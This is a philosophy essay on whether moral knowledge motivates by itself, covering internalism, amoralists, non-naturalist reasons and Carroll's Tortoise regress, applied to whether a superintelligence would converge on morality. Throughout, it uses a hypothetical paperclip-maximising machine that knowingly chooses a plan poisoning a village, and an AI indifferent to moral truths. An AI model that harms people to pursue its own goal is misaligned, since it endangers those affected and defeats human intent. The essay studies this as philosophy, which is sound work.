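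Shafer-Landau holds a position between McDowell's and Foot's. He thinks moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but do not always do so, since exhaustion, depression or overwhelming contrary impulses can prevent it. He therefore rejects both the Humean theory and internalism. Refuting the Humean theory would not establish premise 4, because moral beliefs might be able to motivate some minds by themselves but not others.

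### Brink's externalism

In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink argues that moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts, and that whether they motivate people depends on the content of their moral views and on what they want. He doesn't think this makes moral motivation rare or accidental. If Hume was right that sympathy is a deep and common feature of human psychology, then most people will predictably have some desire to do what they think morality requires.

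Brink's view fits the comparison with mathematics best of all the answers. On this view, a moral discovery would affect an agent's conduct much as an arithmetical one does, by showing it how to do something it already cares about. For the same reason, it supports the convergence argument least. Brink explains why moral beliefs move humans by pointing to human nature, and that explanation doesn't apply to a mind that lacks sympathy or anything like it.

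### The amoralist

Brink's main argument for externalism is that amoralists are possible. An amoralist is someone who appears to make competent moral judgements but is unmoved by them. For example, a burglar might agree that burglary is wrong, explain why very well by describing how frightened his victims are, and still not care. He is not confused or depressed, and he plans his burglaries with energy. Brink thinks that such people are conceivable and that some exist. If he is right that they are conceivable, simple internalism is false, whether or not any exist.

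The philosopher R. M. Hare had already offered internalists a reply. He thought people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. On this view, the burglar who calls burglary wrong means only that other people call it wrong, so he makes no moral judgement himself. A convict hoping for a lighter sentence may use the word in the same way when he tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong".

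This works less well if the burglar's opinions are his own. Perhaps he has read the arguments about animals and concluded that eating meat is wrong, but goes on eating it without a qualm. If everyone in his town approves of eating meat, he cannot be reporting what the town thinks. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, answers that an outsider can interpret a moral code better than the people who live by it, just as an atheist can interpret scripture better than believers. He concedes that this answer covers only minor and local disagreements. Lenman thinks that if an amoralist disagreed with everyone about nearly everything, it would be deeply puzzling what he was talking about.

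Smith gives a subtler reply in *The Moral Problem*, using the example of a woman, blind from birth, whose colour-detecting device lets her call ripe tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers think she has mastered the word "red". Others think mastery requires the ability to have the visual experience. Smith points out that her reliability does not settle the dispute, because both sides already accept it. Likewise, he says, the burglar's reliability in picking out wrong acts does not show that he has mastered the word "wrong", if mastery requires a motive to avoid them.

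Smith's comparison shows that describing the burglar is not enough to prove Brink right, but it does not prove Smith right either. Critics such as Sigrún Svavarsdóttir think that denying amoralists a grasp of moral concepts is ad hoc. The blind woman also seems to know that ripe tomatoes are red, even if she does not know what red looks like. If the burglar knows in the same way that burglary is wrong, he is still a problem for premise 4.

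Lenman imagines a planet, Amorality, populated entirely by amoralists, who are very good at discovering moral facts but indifferent to them. Its universities have morality departments, where moral scientists record their discoveries with the detachment of pure mathematicians. Lenman thinks this story is preposterous, but that it should not be if externalism is true. In his view, a single amoralist seems possible only because we imagine him among people who do care, whose use of "wrong" he can borrow.

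Lenman supports this with another case. Suppose the inhabitants of Amorality do not eat and know of no creatures that do. Their chemists study a property that happens to belong to all and only the things humans find delicious. Their results would excite human chefs, but Lenman would not say that the aliens had been studying deliciousness, since they have no such concept. Likewise, if their moral scientists' results turned out to matter to us, he thinks this would reflect our responses and not their understanding.

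The story may be less preposterous than Lenman supposes. Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters would presumably find human number theorists just as absurd, since number theorists keep careful records of which numbers are prime and never build a heap. We may be reacting to the idea that anyone could be indifferent to cruelty, and our own attitude to cruelty is enough to explain that reaction. Intuitions about amoralists also vary. When Shaun Nichols surveyed non-philosophers, a majority said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without any motivation to follow them.

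### A dispute about what to call the state

Even if the internalists are right about the burglar and about Amorality, that may not help the convergence argument much. Björklund and colleagues describe an analogy due to the philosopher Jon Tresan. Necessarily, a planet orbits a star, but only because we don't count anything as a planet unless it does, and counting it as one doesn't keep it in orbit. Tresan suggests that, similarly, a belief may count as a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief does nothing to produce the motivation.

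Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, points out that Smith's three claims are compatible if we read the second in Tresan's way, but he doubts that this solves Smith's problem. Smith's considered view is that a moral judgement motivates the person who makes it if she is rational. Strandberg finds it hard to believe that such an elaborate condition is merely a test we use to classify judgements. The condition seems to need an explanation in terms of what the judgement is about.

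If Tresan is right, however, internalism should not reassure us about an indifferent superintelligence. We could refuse to call its beliefs about wrongness moral judgements, as astronomers might refuse to call a wandering body a planet, but it would be just as indifferent. The convergence argument would also fail earlier, at premise 3. Premise 4 would be true, because nothing would count as moral knowledge without a motive. But premise 3 would then be true only if the superintelligence already had the motive, and its intelligence would be no evidence of that.

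Tresan's own version is deferred and communal. He thinks a belief counts as moral if beliefs with the same content come with motivation in the believer's community. On that view, an AI that lived among humans and shared their language could perhaps make genuine moral judgements without being moved by them at all, because the humans' motivation would be enough to make those judgements moral.

### Depression

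The burglar is a controversial example, but Michael Stocker (1979) and Alfred Mele (1996) described more familiar kinds of people. Stocker argued that people can lose all desire for something through tiredness, despair or apathy and still see that it is good. Mele described a woman who has looked after her sick uncle for years because she believes she ought to. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she falls into a deep depression. She still believes she ought to help her uncle, but she has no motivation at all to do it.

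It would be strange to say that this woman has stopped understanding the word "ought", or that she now means only what other people call obligatory. She also does not seem to have changed her mind about her uncle. Michael Cholbi replies, according to Björklund and colleagues, that real depression does not involve the complete lack of moral motivation that the example assumes. He may be right about real patients, and guilt is a common symptom of depression. But simple internalism is a claim about what must be the case, so Mele's woman only has to be possible to count against it.

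Conditional internalists can accept her case, since she is neither psychologically normal nor, perhaps, fully rational. But their claim is empty if "normal" or "rational" just means "motivated by one's moral judgements", so they need another definition. Normality is also a poor condition for applying internalism to machines, because what is normal for humans implies nothing about other kinds of mind. Only a condition like rationality could plausibly apply to every intelligent agent.

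Depression is also a poor model for an indifferent AI. Mele's woman has presumably lost interest in most things, whereas the burglar and the paperclip machine pursue their goals vigorously. An internalist can therefore make an exception for her without making one for them.

### Whether it is a vice to want to do whatever is right

Smith's main argument against externalism concerns good people. *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) illustrates it with a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats and, being good and strong-willed, she now wants to. Internalists can say that her new motive came with her new judgement. Externalists have to find some desire that explains the change, and her old desire to vote libertarian cannot explain it. Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right, which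 leads her to want to do whatever she currently thinks is right.

Someone who says "I want a sloop" may mean that any sloop will do (the *de dicto* reading) or that she wants a particular sloop (the *de re* reading). Smith holds that a good person wants to do what is right only in the *de re* sense. She cares about honesty, or her children, or other people's welfare, and these are in fact the things that make acts right. If a man saves his wife rather than a stranger, but wants to save her only because he wants to do the right thing and this happens to be it, something is wrong with him. Smith calls caring only about doing what one thinks right "a fetish or moral vice".

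Externalists have several replies. David Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to form a direct desire to do each act she comes to believe is right, without needing a desire to do what is right as such. Svavarsdóttir defends a motive closer to the one Smith attacks. On her account a good person has a standing desire to be moral, which includes a concern for being honest, fair and kind. This desire can start a new one that later continues without it. A man might begin visiting a lonely neighbour because he thinks he should, and after a few months visit because he likes to see her cheer up.

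Lillehammer adds that the example of the wife doesn't involve a change of values, although that was what the externalist had to explain. When people's values do change, a general desire to do right can be admirable. He describes someone who has always thought morality undemanding and comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything he has. It is hardly a vice if he does not yet want to do this for its own sake. In another of Lillehammer's examples, a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and indifferent to his feelings meets a very charming man at a party, but refuses an affair because she thinks it would be wrong. In a third, a father who learns that his son is a murderer goes to the police, knowing that the boy will be executed, and nobody would think better of him for wanting that for its own sake.

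These examples show that the charge of fetishism fails in general, though Smith may still be right about a man who has no other motive for saving his wife. They also suggest that a mind expecting to learn surprising moral truths could not rely on direct concern for the things it already values. That concern would not make it act on those truths whatever they turned out to be, just as Alice's wish to help the poor would not make her stop helping them if something else turned out to be better. The mind would need the general desire that Smith distrusts, or Copp's disposition to form new desires to match its new beliefs. Externalists think a mind can lack both and would not acquire either merely by learning which acts are right.

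## Reasons as facts: the non-naturalist answer

The burglar who agrees that burglary is wrong but does not care seems to be missing something. Externalists can explain his indifference by saying that he lacks a desire most people have, but this makes it sound like a mere difference in taste. Some realists hold that his victims' fear is a reason for him to leave their houses alone, even if nothing he wants inclines him to. On their view, it remains a reason even if he overlooks it or does not care.

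*Normativity* (Parfit, 2006) introduces this view with a story told by Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that people use the word "matters" to express concern, and that since he was concerned about several things, he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks Hare did not understand another use of the word. People who say that suffering matters may mean that it really does matter, which could be true even if nobody were concerned about it.

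### Facts about what counts in favour of what

Scanlon (2014), in *Being Realistic About Reasons*, defends the view that there are irreducibly normative truths about reasons for action. As the philosopher Bruce Russell explains in a review of *Being Realistic About Reasons*, Scanlon treats "is a reason for" as a relation with four places,

R(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*),

which holds when the fact *p* is a reason for a person *x* in circumstances *c* to do *a*. For example, the fact that the ice is thin (*p*) is a reason for a skater (*x*) standing at the edge of a lake (*c*) to stay off it (*a*).

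Normative truths are irreducible if nobody can restate them without using the idea of a reason or another normative idea. Parfit says that to call suffering bad is to say that we have reason to prevent or relieve it, which only explains one normative idea by another. He compares this with time, which nobody can explain without referring to time. Some normative truths also have no further explanation. Many diseases are bad because they cause suffering, but Parfit thinks nobody can say what makes suffering bad.

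Some philosophers instead reduce reasons to desires. Mark Schroeder holds that facts about reasons just are facts about what would satisfy the agent's desires. The paperclip machine would then have no reason to spare the village unless doing so helped it make paperclips. Scanlon told Marshall, in the interview *what we owe each other*, that he had long assumed many reasons depended on desires and was rather shocked to find that he no longer believed it. He wants many things each day that he has no reason to pursue. When a desire did seem to give someone a reason, he found that the reason always came from some feature of the thing she wanted, such as its being pleasant. Someone who wants a second slice of cake sees its taste as a reason to eat it, and can still ask whether that is a good reason.

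Shafer-Landau's *Moral Realism* (2003) defends irreducible moral facts in particular. Faraci, in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, calls Shafer-Landau arguably the philosopher most responsible for the current revival of this kind of non-naturalism. One of Shafer-Landau's arguments concerns blame. People blame a cruel man even if kindness would satisfy none of his desires. But it would be unfair to blame him for not doing what he had no reason to do. So if the blame is fair, he had a reason to be kind that did not depend on his desires. Someone who doubts such reasons exist can reply that we may call the man cruel, and protect ourselves from him, without claiming that he had a reason to be kind.

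Enoch (2011), in *Taking Morality Seriously*, argues that there are objective and universal normative truths that do not reduce to natural ones. One of his arguments compares these truths with electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because they need them to explain what they observe, and people cannot sensibly give up explaining things. Enoch thinks they cannot sensibly give up deliberating either. A student deliberating about whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher is trying to find the better answer, not just picking one as she might pick between identical tins on a shelf. Enoch argues that this commits her to there being a better answer. He concludes that she is as entitled to believe in normative truths as physicists are in electrons.

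The argument is weakest in its claim about what someone choosing a career is committed to. She might be looking for the career that best fits what she cares about, without supposing that anything independent of her makes one choice correct. Faraci reports that Hartry Field, in a compliment on the back cover of Enoch's book, ranks it "pretty high" among texts that argue for an obviously false conclusion.

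### Truths that need no place among physical things

Scanlon's defence of normative truths grew partly out of an undergraduate thesis on whether numbers and sets exist. He told Marshall that his desk is real because it has physical properties such as weight, solidity and a location, and that it doesn't need any further metaphysical existence. Numbers have mathematical properties instead, and Scanlon thinks they need nothing else for statements about them to be true. Likewise, he thinks we can answer whether a fact is a reason for someone by thinking about reasons.

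Scanlon calls mathematics, science and practical reasoning domains. The standards of each domain settle which of its statements are true, provided that those statements don't conflict with the statements of another domain. For example, science can refute the claim that witches turn milk sour, because it is a claim about causes. But the claim that pain is a reason not to touch a hot stove makes no prediction that science could contradict. People who think that natural science sets the standard for every domain tend to look for special objects that make statements about numbers or reasons true. Scanlon's reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this search fairly hopeless.

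In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) likewise compares normative truths with truths of logic and mathematics, and with truths about what is possible or necessary. He thinks none of these has weighty implications about what exists. He says mathematicians need not fear that all of arithmetic might be false because there are no numbers.

The comparison also helps explain how people could know normative truths. Scanlon told Marshall that he would die if he jumped out of the window next to him, and that he knows this is a reason not to jump. He thinks people learn such truths by careful thought, as they learn mathematical ones, although he grants that normative judgements are much more open to doubt. Mathematicians have well-developed accounts of parts of their subject, but nobody has a comparable account of reasons.

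Russell objects that Scanlon sometimes seems to treat a domain's standards as determining what people are justified in believing, and sometimes as determining what is true. These can differ, because someone can reason well from justified beliefs and still reach a false conclusion. If the standards only justify beliefs, Scanlon has not explained what makes the beliefs true.

Domains may also be too easy to set up. The pebble-sorters have standards for heaps, and their judgement that a heap of 91 is incorrect conflicts with nothing in physics or arithmetic. Scanlon could accept that their judgement is true by their standards, but he would then have to explain why people should be guided by truths about reasons rather than truths about heaps. According to a *Book review* in *Utilitas*, Enoch differs from Parfit and Scanlon in wanting a metaphysically robust non-naturalism. But even if normative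 facts exist as fully as mountains do, that alone does not explain why anyone should be guided by them.

### What normative truths are about

Non-naturalists can say that normative truths resemble mathematical ones in how they exist and how people know them, but not in what they are about, since no theorem is about what to do. Someone who learns the factors of 1,957 and doesn't care has not misunderstood them. But if someone agrees that she has decisive reason to leave a burning house and then asks what that has to do with whether to leave, she does seem to have misunderstood what she agreed to.

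The philosopher Michael Huemer uses this difference against the Humean theory in his essay *Moral Motivation*. He thinks the theory seems plausible because people consider only descriptive beliefs, such as the belief that a train is leaving soon, and then hastily generalize to evaluative ones. His point applies to the arithmetic of Hume's merchant and to the paperclip machine's theorem about wire, because the fact that arithmetical beliefs don't motivate by themselves doesn't show that moral beliefs don't.

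But a belief about what to do may still not cause anyone to do it. Similarly, to judge that a film is funny is roughly to judge that it deserves laughter, and a tired critic may judge this correctly without laughing.

### Normative and motivating force

Parfit distinguishes a consideration's normative force (whether it counts in favour of an act) from its motivating force (its tendency to move someone). In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) describes a man who jumps into a canal because he wrongly thinks he has a reason to. His belief explains why he jumped, but nothing counted in favour of jumping. If he also failed to notice that the canal was frozen, he had a reason not to jump that did not motivate him.

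The man by the canal did not know about a reason he had, but knowing about a reason does not guarantee a motive either. Parfit imagines concluding that he should jump from a burning building because nothing else will save his life. He must still decide to jump, and if he is irrational he may not. He also discusses Williams's example of a person who needs medicine to protect his health but does not care about his future, and would not care even if he knew all the facts and deliberated flawlessly. Parfit believes that this person still has reasons to care about his future and ought rationally to take the medicine.

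On this view, an agent can have a decisive reason and be completely unmoved by it. Parfit thinks many philosophers miss this possibility. Korsgaard, for example, asks how an argument could show that utilitarianism is normative if it cannot motivate the reader to become a utilitarian. Parfit thinks the argument might show what the reader ought to do without motivating the reader to do it.

Someone can accept what Parfit says about the medicine and still deny that everybody has a reason to be moral. Some philosophers think that people have reasons to look after themselves, whatever their desires, but that wrongdoers do not always have a reason to act differently. If these philosophers are right, the paperclip machine could know that poisoning the village is wrong without having any reason to refrain.

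### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would have no ordinary way of knowing about them. He found them strange, or "queer", partly because of the power they would need to have over people. His model was Plato's Good, which nobody could know without pursuing it, and he said that an objectively good end would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. Natural facts lack this power. The fact that a kettle has boiled moves someone who wants tea but not someone who doesn't. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values, and that ordinary moral judgements are false because they presuppose such values.

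Non-naturalists can reply that normative facts do not have this power. Parfit says many philosophers have hoped to find moral truths that could not fail to motivate us, and he thinks it realistic to give up that hope.

Mackie could still find it strange that anything counts in favour of an act regardless of what the agent wants. One reply is that reasons for belief are just as strange. Footprints on a beach are a reason to believe that someone has walked there, even for a visitor who would rather believe she is alone. If Mackie's argument is a reason to stop believing in objective values, it too is a reason whether or not readers want it to be. His defenders may say that reasons for belief depend on wanting to know the truth, but they would then have to explain why the footprints are still a reason for the visitor if she stops wanting to know.

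Even if this reply succeeds, it does not help the convergence argument, because premise 4 requires moral facts with something like the power Mackie described. Realists must either defend that power against Mackie's objection or get the motive from somewhere else, presumably from the agent.

### Williams on reasons and what the agent already wants

Bernard Williams thought that people's reasons depend on their existing motives. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. On his view, people have a reason to do only what they could come to want by deliberating soundly from their present motives, without false beliefs, so wanting to do something is not enough to give them a reason to do it.

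1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he must be able to act for that reason.
2. He can act for it only if sound deliberation could lead him to be moved by it.
3. Sound deliberation starts from motives that he already has.

The conclusion is that a person has no reason to do something if he could not reach a motive for it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has.

Williams applied this to a man who treats his wife badly and whose attitudes would survive any amount of informed deliberation. He thought we could say that it would be better if the husband were more considerate, but asked what we would add by saying that he has a reason to be. Parfit answers that we would add what Williams denies, that the husband has a reason. He thinks the question rests on the assumption that claims about reasons must either change how people behave or merely classify them as vile.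 A claim about reasons could instead be true of someone it does not influence, just as the Nazis acted wrongly even if the wrongness of their acts had no effect on them.

Scanlon gives a different diagnosis. He told Marshall that Williams was drawn to the idea that something is a reason for a person only if it would be irrational of him not to recognise it. Scanlon thinks the idea is mistaken, because the husband may reason perfectly well about everything he notices and still fail to see that his wife's unhappiness is a reason to treat her better.

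If Scanlon is right that someone can miss a reason without being irrational, premise 3 is harder to defend. A machine might make no errors of reasoning and still never recognise that suffering counts against a plan. People usually defend premise 3 by saying that a better reasoner would also be better at ethics, but they would need another argument to show that it would notice such reasons.

Williams and Parfit disagree about whether the husband has a reason, but neither expects the reason to change him. If the paperclip machine is like the husband, Williams and Parfit would also disagree about whether it has a reason to spare the village, but both would expect it to choose plan A.

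### How Scanlon and Enoch explain motivation

Non-naturalists still need to explain why people so often do what they judge they have reason to do. Scanlon thinks rational agents, by their nature, can make judgements about reasons and will act on those judgements in so far as they are not irrational. Russell compares a rational person to a chocolate lover. Necessarily, a rational person is generally moved by what she takes to be a reason, just as a chocolate lover is generally moved to eat what she takes to be chocolate.

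Scanlon told Marshall that his explanation of action exactly parallels Hare's. Hare held that a moral judgement is the acceptance of an imperative, which is logically linked with action. But people can accept an imperative and fail to follow it, so Hare also had to assume that people are normally rational. Scanlon makes the same assumption about people who accept judgements about reasons. He concludes that his view explains action no worse than Hare's.

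This is a good defence against Hare, but it does not explain how anyone becomes rational in the relevant sense. Telling someone that a cake contains chocolate doesn't make her like chocolate. Scanlon could fairly say that responding to reasons is not a taste, and that a creature that didn't respond to them would not be a rational agent at all. But, as with Tresan's planets, a definition settles only what we call something. It doesn't make a creature respond to reasons, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would be a rational agent in this sense merely because it was extremely good at prediction and planning.

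Parfit similarly assumes that a fully rational person is moved by her beliefs about what she ought to do, and acts on them when they apply. This is close to enkrasia, the rational requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do.

Enoch's account is closer to Hume's. Enoch holds that normative truths can move people much as other truths do, when people believe them and care about them. The belief that there is a reason to visit a sick friend moves someone who wants to do what she has reason to do. Smith distrusted this kind of general desire. It is common among humans, but an agent could lack it.

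Enoch also relies on human history to explain how people came to have roughly accurate normative beliefs. Evolution shaped those beliefs to help people survive, and he thinks survival is at least somewhat good, so the beliefs tend to fit the normative truths well enough for careful thought to improve them. A machine has no such history. It might pick up human beliefs about reasons if it learned from human writing, but whether it also picked up the desire to act on them would depend on its training.

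### Dasgupta on what makes a property authoritative

Shamik Dasgupta raised a different problem in *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017). Non-naturalists hold that goodness is a property natural science cannot describe. If we give that property the neutral name P, we can ask why anyone should promote it. If physicists discovered that some particles had a previously unknown property, nobody would conclude that we ought to make more of those particles. Calling P "goodness" doesn't explain why we should promote it. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar complaint about laws of nature, remarking that nobody gets mighty biceps just by being called Armstrong. According to *a critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism*, Dasgupta concludes that since nobody can say why P should be promoted, P cannot be goodness.

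A non-naturalist may reply that the question "Why should I do what I have most reason to do?" is empty, because it already asks for a reason and so contains its own answer. Dasgupta can accept this about the property of being supported by reasons, whatever that property really is. He asks why we should think the non-naturalist's extra property is that one.

Richard Yetter Chappell has a more promising reply, which is that non-naturalists don't have to say anyone should care about P itself. A decent person cares about people who are in pain, and the normative truth is that their pain is worth preventing. It would be odd to relieve someone's headache for the sake of a non-natural property. It is also much harder to wonder why agony deserves my attention than why an undescribed property does. The truth about reasons is about what is worth caring about, and it isn't itself one more thing to care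 about.

McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, tries to explain this authority by analysing the authoritative "ought" through the standards that govern the activity of non-arbitrary selection. Roughly, someone who tries to choose non-arbitrarily is already subject to those standards, so she cannot dismiss them as someone else's rules. This explains more than calling the property normative does, but it is most convincing for agents who are trying to choose non-arbitrarily. The paperclip machine always picks the plan that yields the most paperclips, so its choices are not random, but it has never asked whether paperclips are worth making.

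### The paperclip machine's mistake

If non-naturalism is true, the paperclip machine may be making a factual mistake, as Biko did when he declared a heap of 91 correct. The harm to the villagers is a reason against plan A, and the machine gives it no weight.

Suppose this harm is serious enough to deserve a penalty of 10,000 paperclips. Plan A would then be worth 1,000 − 10,000, or −9,000, while plan B would still be worth 900. The machine attaches no penalty, so it values A at 1,000 and chooses A. It may not know what the penalty ought to be, and a philosopher could perhaps teach it. But it could then work out that A is worth −9,000 and still choose A, because its choice depends on the penalty it does attach. Learning what penalty it ought to attach would only give it another true belief.

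The machine corrects mistakes such as the one about the wire because they leave it with fewer paperclips. Correcting its mistake about the villagers would mean making 900 paperclips instead of 1,000, which is worse by its own goal. If Parfit is right, it still has a normative reason to change, but that reason need not affect what it does.

Someone who learns that she has overlooked a reason will usually stop and reconsider because, unlike the machine, she already wants to do what she has reason to do. Parfit observes that people who ask moral questions may already have decided to do whatever they conclude they ought to do, in which case the answer also settles what they will do. The machine has made no such decision. Korsgaard objects to realists generally that an agent who knows a normative truth must still apply it, and Clarke-Doane argues that even knowing what one ought to do leaves open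 what to do.

Parfit and Scanlon would call the machine irrational if it judged that it had decisive reason to choose B but chose A. If it made no judgements about reasons, it might not be a rational agent in Scanlon's sense, no matter how intelligent it was in Bostrom's sense. A defender of the convergence argument could use Parfit's and Scanlon's accounts of motivation to support premise 4, but would first have to show that enough skill at prediction and planning makes an agent rational in their sense.

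## Why knowing a rule of inference is not yet drawing the inference

Defenders of the convergence argument can point out that knowledge changes people's minds whenever they draw a conclusion. Suppose a traveller believes that if it is past midnight, the last bus has gone. She sees from a clock that it is past midnight and concludes that the last bus has gone, though she doesn't want this to be true. Her earlier beliefs and her grasp of logic seem to have produced a new state of mind without any desire. If knowledge can do this in logic, perhaps knowing a moral truth can produce a new motive.

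*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an 1895 comic dialogue by the mathematician and logician Lewis Carroll, makes the example look less helpful. It describes a reader who knows that a conclusion follows but does not draw it.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno had argued that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise, because he would first have to cover an endless series of distances. In Carroll's story Achilles has overtaken the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps. It is a piece of reasoning from Euclid, with two premises and a conclusion:

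- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise imagines a reader who accepts A and B but not the conditional that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles thinks such a reader should give up Euclid. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as that reader and force it by logic to accept Z.

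Achilles asks it to accept the missing conditional:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C in his notebook. It now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. When Achilles protests that Z follows from all three, the Tortoise remarks that this is another conditional, which it might have failed to see:

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

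The Tortoise grants D as soon as Achilles has written it down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles says that Logic will now force it to. "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," the Tortoise replies, and it has him enter E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. The narrator has to leave for the bank, and when he passes the spot some months later, Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

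Carroll's dialogue doesn't explain what has gone wrong. According to *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise* (Engel, 2005), the most common explanation is that Achilles treats a rule of inference as a premise. A premise is something to reason from, while a rule is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that allows someone to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Each time Achilles writes down that the step to Z is a good one, he gives the Tortoise one more premise, and the Tortoise still has to take the step.

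The philosopher W. V. Quine used the same difficulty against the idea that logic is true by convention. Suppose people adopted a general convention that any two sentences of the form *p* and "if *p* then *q*" imply *q*. To apply the convention to the traveller's bus, they would have to reason from the general statement to the particular case, so they would already need the kind of inference the convention was supposed to establish.

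### A program with nothing but premises

Suppose a program stores a list of sentences that includes "p" and "if p then q" but not "q". When a user asks whether a sentence is true, the program answers yes if that exact sentence is in the list and no otherwise. It therefore answers no when asked about "q".

A user could add "if p, and if p then q, then q", which corresponds to Achilles's C. The program would still answer no, because the new sentence isn't "q" either. The user could add any number of conditionals of this kind and get the same answer.

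Now suppose a programmer adds the function `infer`:

```python
store = {"p", ("if", "p", "q")}

def infer():
    for s in list(store):
        if s[0] == "if" and s[1] in store:
            store.add(s[2])
```

The function looks for conditionals in the store whose first part is also there, and adds the second part of each. It finds "p" and "if p then q", so it adds "q". It would have added "q" without any of the user's extra conditionals.

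The function is also text in the computer's memory, but the computer carries it out, whereas it only searches the sentences in the store. A more flexible program could carry out any rule in its store, so a user could change how it reasons by adding a sentence. This program resembles a person who wants to do whatever is best. But adding the sentence "carry out the rules in the store" to the original program's store would not turn it into the flexible one.

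Someone may object that the original program doesn't believe anything, since a list of sentences is not a mind. Max Black, whom Engel quotes, held a similar view about people. He thought that if we say someone understands and accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but not *q*, we have described nothing at all. This is like the internalist's reply about the burglar, that he cannot really be judging burglary wrong. It has more force here, because a person who never drew any conclusion from a conditional would hardly understand the word "if". But people do miss particular inferences. A man who understands "if" may know that the library closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and still walk there with his books.

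Even if Black is right, his point is about when we may say that someone accepts the premises. If accepting them requires a disposition to infer, then a creature without that disposition doesn't accept them, and we cannot instill it by giving the creature more sentences.

### Was the extra premise ever needed?

The philosopher J. F. Thomson argued in 1960 that Achilles should never have asked the Tortoise to accept C. Z already follows from A and B, whether or not the Tortoise sees this, so the Tortoise is wrong to claim that it is under no logical necessity to accept Z until it has accepted C.

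Thomson's point applies to any argument. If the conclusion already follows, adding a conditional that links the premises to the conclusion is redundant. If it doesn't follow, the conditional is false, so adding it doesn't help. For example, "all cats are mammals" and "Rex is a mammal" do not imply that Rex is a cat. Adding the premise "if all cats are mammals and Rex is a mammal, Rex must be a cat" makes the argument valid, but nobody should accept that premise.

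Thomson also noticed that the Tortoise's objection changes. When it doubts C, it has missed a point about equality. When it accepts C and doubts D, it has missed a point about the word "if", which a reader puzzled about equality would probably see at once. So no real reader has the difficulty that the endless series describes, and Thomson thought the series was a distraction.

Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, also places the link between premises and conclusion outside the premises. She argues that arguments are by their nature presuppositional. Roughly, someone who says "therefore" takes for granted that the conclusion follows, much as someone who asks when a friend stopped smoking takes for granted that he used to smoke.

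If Thomson is right, Achilles can stop adding premises, but he still hasn't got the Tortoise to accept Z. Thomson explained the "must" in "you must accept Z" as a warning that anyone who asserts A and B and denies Z has said at least one false thing, however the facts turn out. This explains well what accepting A and B commits people to, but people don't always do what they have committed themselves to. Engel therefore distinguishes whether Z follows, and whether it is reasonable to believe Z, from what moves anyone to believe it. He imagines a man who believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but has sworn to his mother that he will never believe *q*. The man has a normative reason to believe *q*, as the shopkeeper had a reason to repay his customer, but the reason doesn't move him.

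### Skills, attitudes and descriptions

Gilbert Ryle thought Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise showed that knowing how to reason is different from knowing facts. On his view, memorising which conclusions follow from which premises does not enable anyone to infer, just as memorising a swimming manual does not enable anyone to swim. He noted that people could reason before any logician formulated modus ponens.

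Ryle's distinction fits the program well, since the function gives it something to do rather than something to look up. But having a skill doesn't guarantee using it, just as a good swimmer may stay on the beach. The Tortoise probably reasons very well, since it spots the next conditional so quickly, but it doesn't apply its skill to Z. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have argued against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts, with a special relationship to action. If they are right, the Tortoise may lack some knowledge after all, but Achilles could supply it only if writing down a fact also supplied that special relationship.

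Others conclude that accepting a rule of inference isn't a matter of believing anything. Besson (2019), in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress*, examines logical expressivism, the counterpart of expressivism about ethics. On this view, knowing modus ponens is having a favourable attitude towards drawing conclusions of a certain type from premises of a certain type. A logical expressivist can say that the Tortoise has never accepted modus ponens, because it isn't in favour of drawing the conclusion. Expressivists argue that only their view offers a way out of the regress.

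Besson rejects this argument and argues that knowing a logical principle is a cognitive state, like knowing a fact. One reason to agree with her is that someone can have an attitude towards an inference without making it, just as someone can favour morning exercise and still stay in bed. An expressivist may reply that the right sort of attitude includes a tendency to infer. But someone who thinks logical knowledge is ordinary knowledge can appeal to the same tendency, and say that the Tortoise knows modus ponens but lacks the tendency to use it. This also seems the more natural description, since the Tortoise agrees with everything Achilles tells it about logic.

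Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, traces the regress to an accidental feature of what Achilles writes down. Each new conditional concerns the earlier premises but not itself, so another can always be added. Achilles could instead have written "Z follows from A, B and this very premise." If the Tortoise accepted that, it could not then doubt whether Z follows from everything it has accepted, because it would be doubting the premise it had just accepted. Some self-referential conditionals can be used to prove anything, so Simchen also gives a version with two premises that refer to each other.

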